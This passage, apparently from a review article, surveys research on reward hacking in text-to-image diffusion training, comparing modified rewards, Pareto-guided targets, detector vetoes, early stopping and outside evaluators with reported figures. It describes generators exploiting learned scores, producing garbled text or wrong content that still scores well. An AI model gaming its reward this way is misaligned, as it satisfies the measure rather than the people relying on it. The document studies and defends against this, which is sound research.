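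The modified reward produced a large improvement on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a training method called AlignProp. Ordinary training raised HPS from 23.57 to 24.93 but lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21, a typical sign of reward hacking. With the modified reward, HPS reached 32.02 and PickScore 21.53. The gains were much smaller on Stable Diffusion 3, where PickScore was 22.40 before training and 22.41 after. Kim and Sim also ran a comparison with 17 human raters, but they consider it too small to be conclusive.

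The method targets errors that depend on fine pixel patterns. Making an object vanish is a much larger change. After a small disturbance, the empty background still scores well and a painted number is still legible. The method also needs a differentiable evaluator, so it can't help when the reward comes from an ordinary program.

### Several rewards at once

Adding a second evaluator helps if the two make different mistakes, but it also creates new ways to earn reward. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared weighted sums of four learned scores on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, counting how often a picture beat the original model's on all four scores rather than comparing averages. With the best weighted sum, 13.4% of pictures did so. Training on one score, HP, alone raised this to 13.7%, but also made more pictures worse on all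 four (4.1%, compared with 2.6%).

The training method PG-OT sets separate targets for each prompt. The original model makes 50 pictures, and the targets are those that no other picture matches or beats on every score. Training moves the scores of weaker pictures towards these targets. A vision-language model checks for early signs of collapse. If it finds any, the program drops the score responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator. In its developers' tests, PG-OT dropped two scores that were relatively poor at predicting human preferences. It improved 17.1% of pictures on all four scores and made 2.4% worse on all four, compared with the original model. Human raters preferred its pictures to the original model's 76% of the time.

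Ba and colleagues blame reward hacking partly on earlier methods that set one maximum score for all prompts, but that maximum is a constant in the loss and doesn't affect the gradient. A more plausible benefit of the new targets is that the generator has already reached those scores, whereas training on a weighted sum always pushes for higher ones. The targets can still include exploits. If one picture in 1,000 is an exploit, about 5% of prompts will have one among their 50 pictures, and an exploit with the highest value on any single score always counts as a target.

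How designers combine scores can matter as much as which scores they choose. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.2-dev on a preference score and two checklists, one for requested content and one for unwanted additions when the prompt called for strict adherence. They examined 205 failures of the trained model and found two recurring faults: unrequested garbled text, and photographic realism in pictures that should have had another style. They then wrote detectors for both.

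Rewarding the generator for satisfying the detectors worked less well than using the detectors as a veto. With the reward, a judge that had no part in training preferred the generator's pictures to the original model's 53% of the time with one preference score and 42% with another. With the veto, the figures were 63% and 57%. Under the veto, a detected fault cancels any positive preference reward, but avoiding the fault earns no extra reward. For example, a detected fault would reduce a normalised preference reward of +1.5 to 0 but leave a reward of −0.5 unchanged.

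The veto looks less effective when compared with training without detectors, which had already reached 64% and 58%. The detectors changed which pictures succeeded, and averaging the weights of the two generators raised the results to 66% and 63%. Each detector covers only a fault that someone has already found. All these figures come from one training run per setting, so differences of one or two percentage points mean little.

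### Early stopping and outside judges

Developers can stop training before the generator deteriorates, without changing the reward. In the exploit example, they would stop near the point where violations are rarest, at about 2%. The score keeps rising beyond that point, so they need another way to recognise it. Black and colleagues judged it by eye. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) criticised this method as hard to scale.

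Ban and colleagues automated the choice of which saved version of a generator to use by having an outside model compare five versions of each generator with the original. This avoids the worst of the decline, but it can only choose among the versions that training produced. When they trained on a preference score alone, even the best version won only 51% of comparisons against the original with one score and 46% when they used another score for training.

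Zhang and colleagues routinely tested generators with evaluators that weren't used in training. They trained on one score, such as aesthetics, and plotted another, such as ImageReward, against it. If the second score stalls or falls while the first rises, the generator is probably exploiting the first. They used this test to compare a KL penalty with periodically resetting part of the critic, a small network that estimates rewards for unfinished pictures. Resetting the critic's active neurons preserved ImageReward better than the KL penalty did, but resetting the inactive ones made the problem worse, which the researchers had not expected.

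An outside evaluator can reveal a fault in the training reward only if it doesn't have the same fault. GARDO's tests list the aesthetic score and ImageReward among the unseen measures, but the method uses both to decide which pictures to penalise, so HPSv3 and PickScore are better evidence in those tests. Even an evaluator that the method never uses can miss a fault. Several of the scores in Hong and colleagues' test were close to chance on malformed objects, so agreement among them would be weak evidence about such defects. Passaro and colleagues note that preference scores judge each picture alone, so they can't detect when a generator keeps making the same one.

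People are the most independent judges available. On Arena, a website where users compare two pictures without knowing which models made them, Ban and colleagues' final version of FLUX.2-dev scored 69 rating points higher than the original, which means it would win about 60% of direct comparisons between the two. But voters choose the picture they like better, and they may not notice that it has five dogs instead of four.
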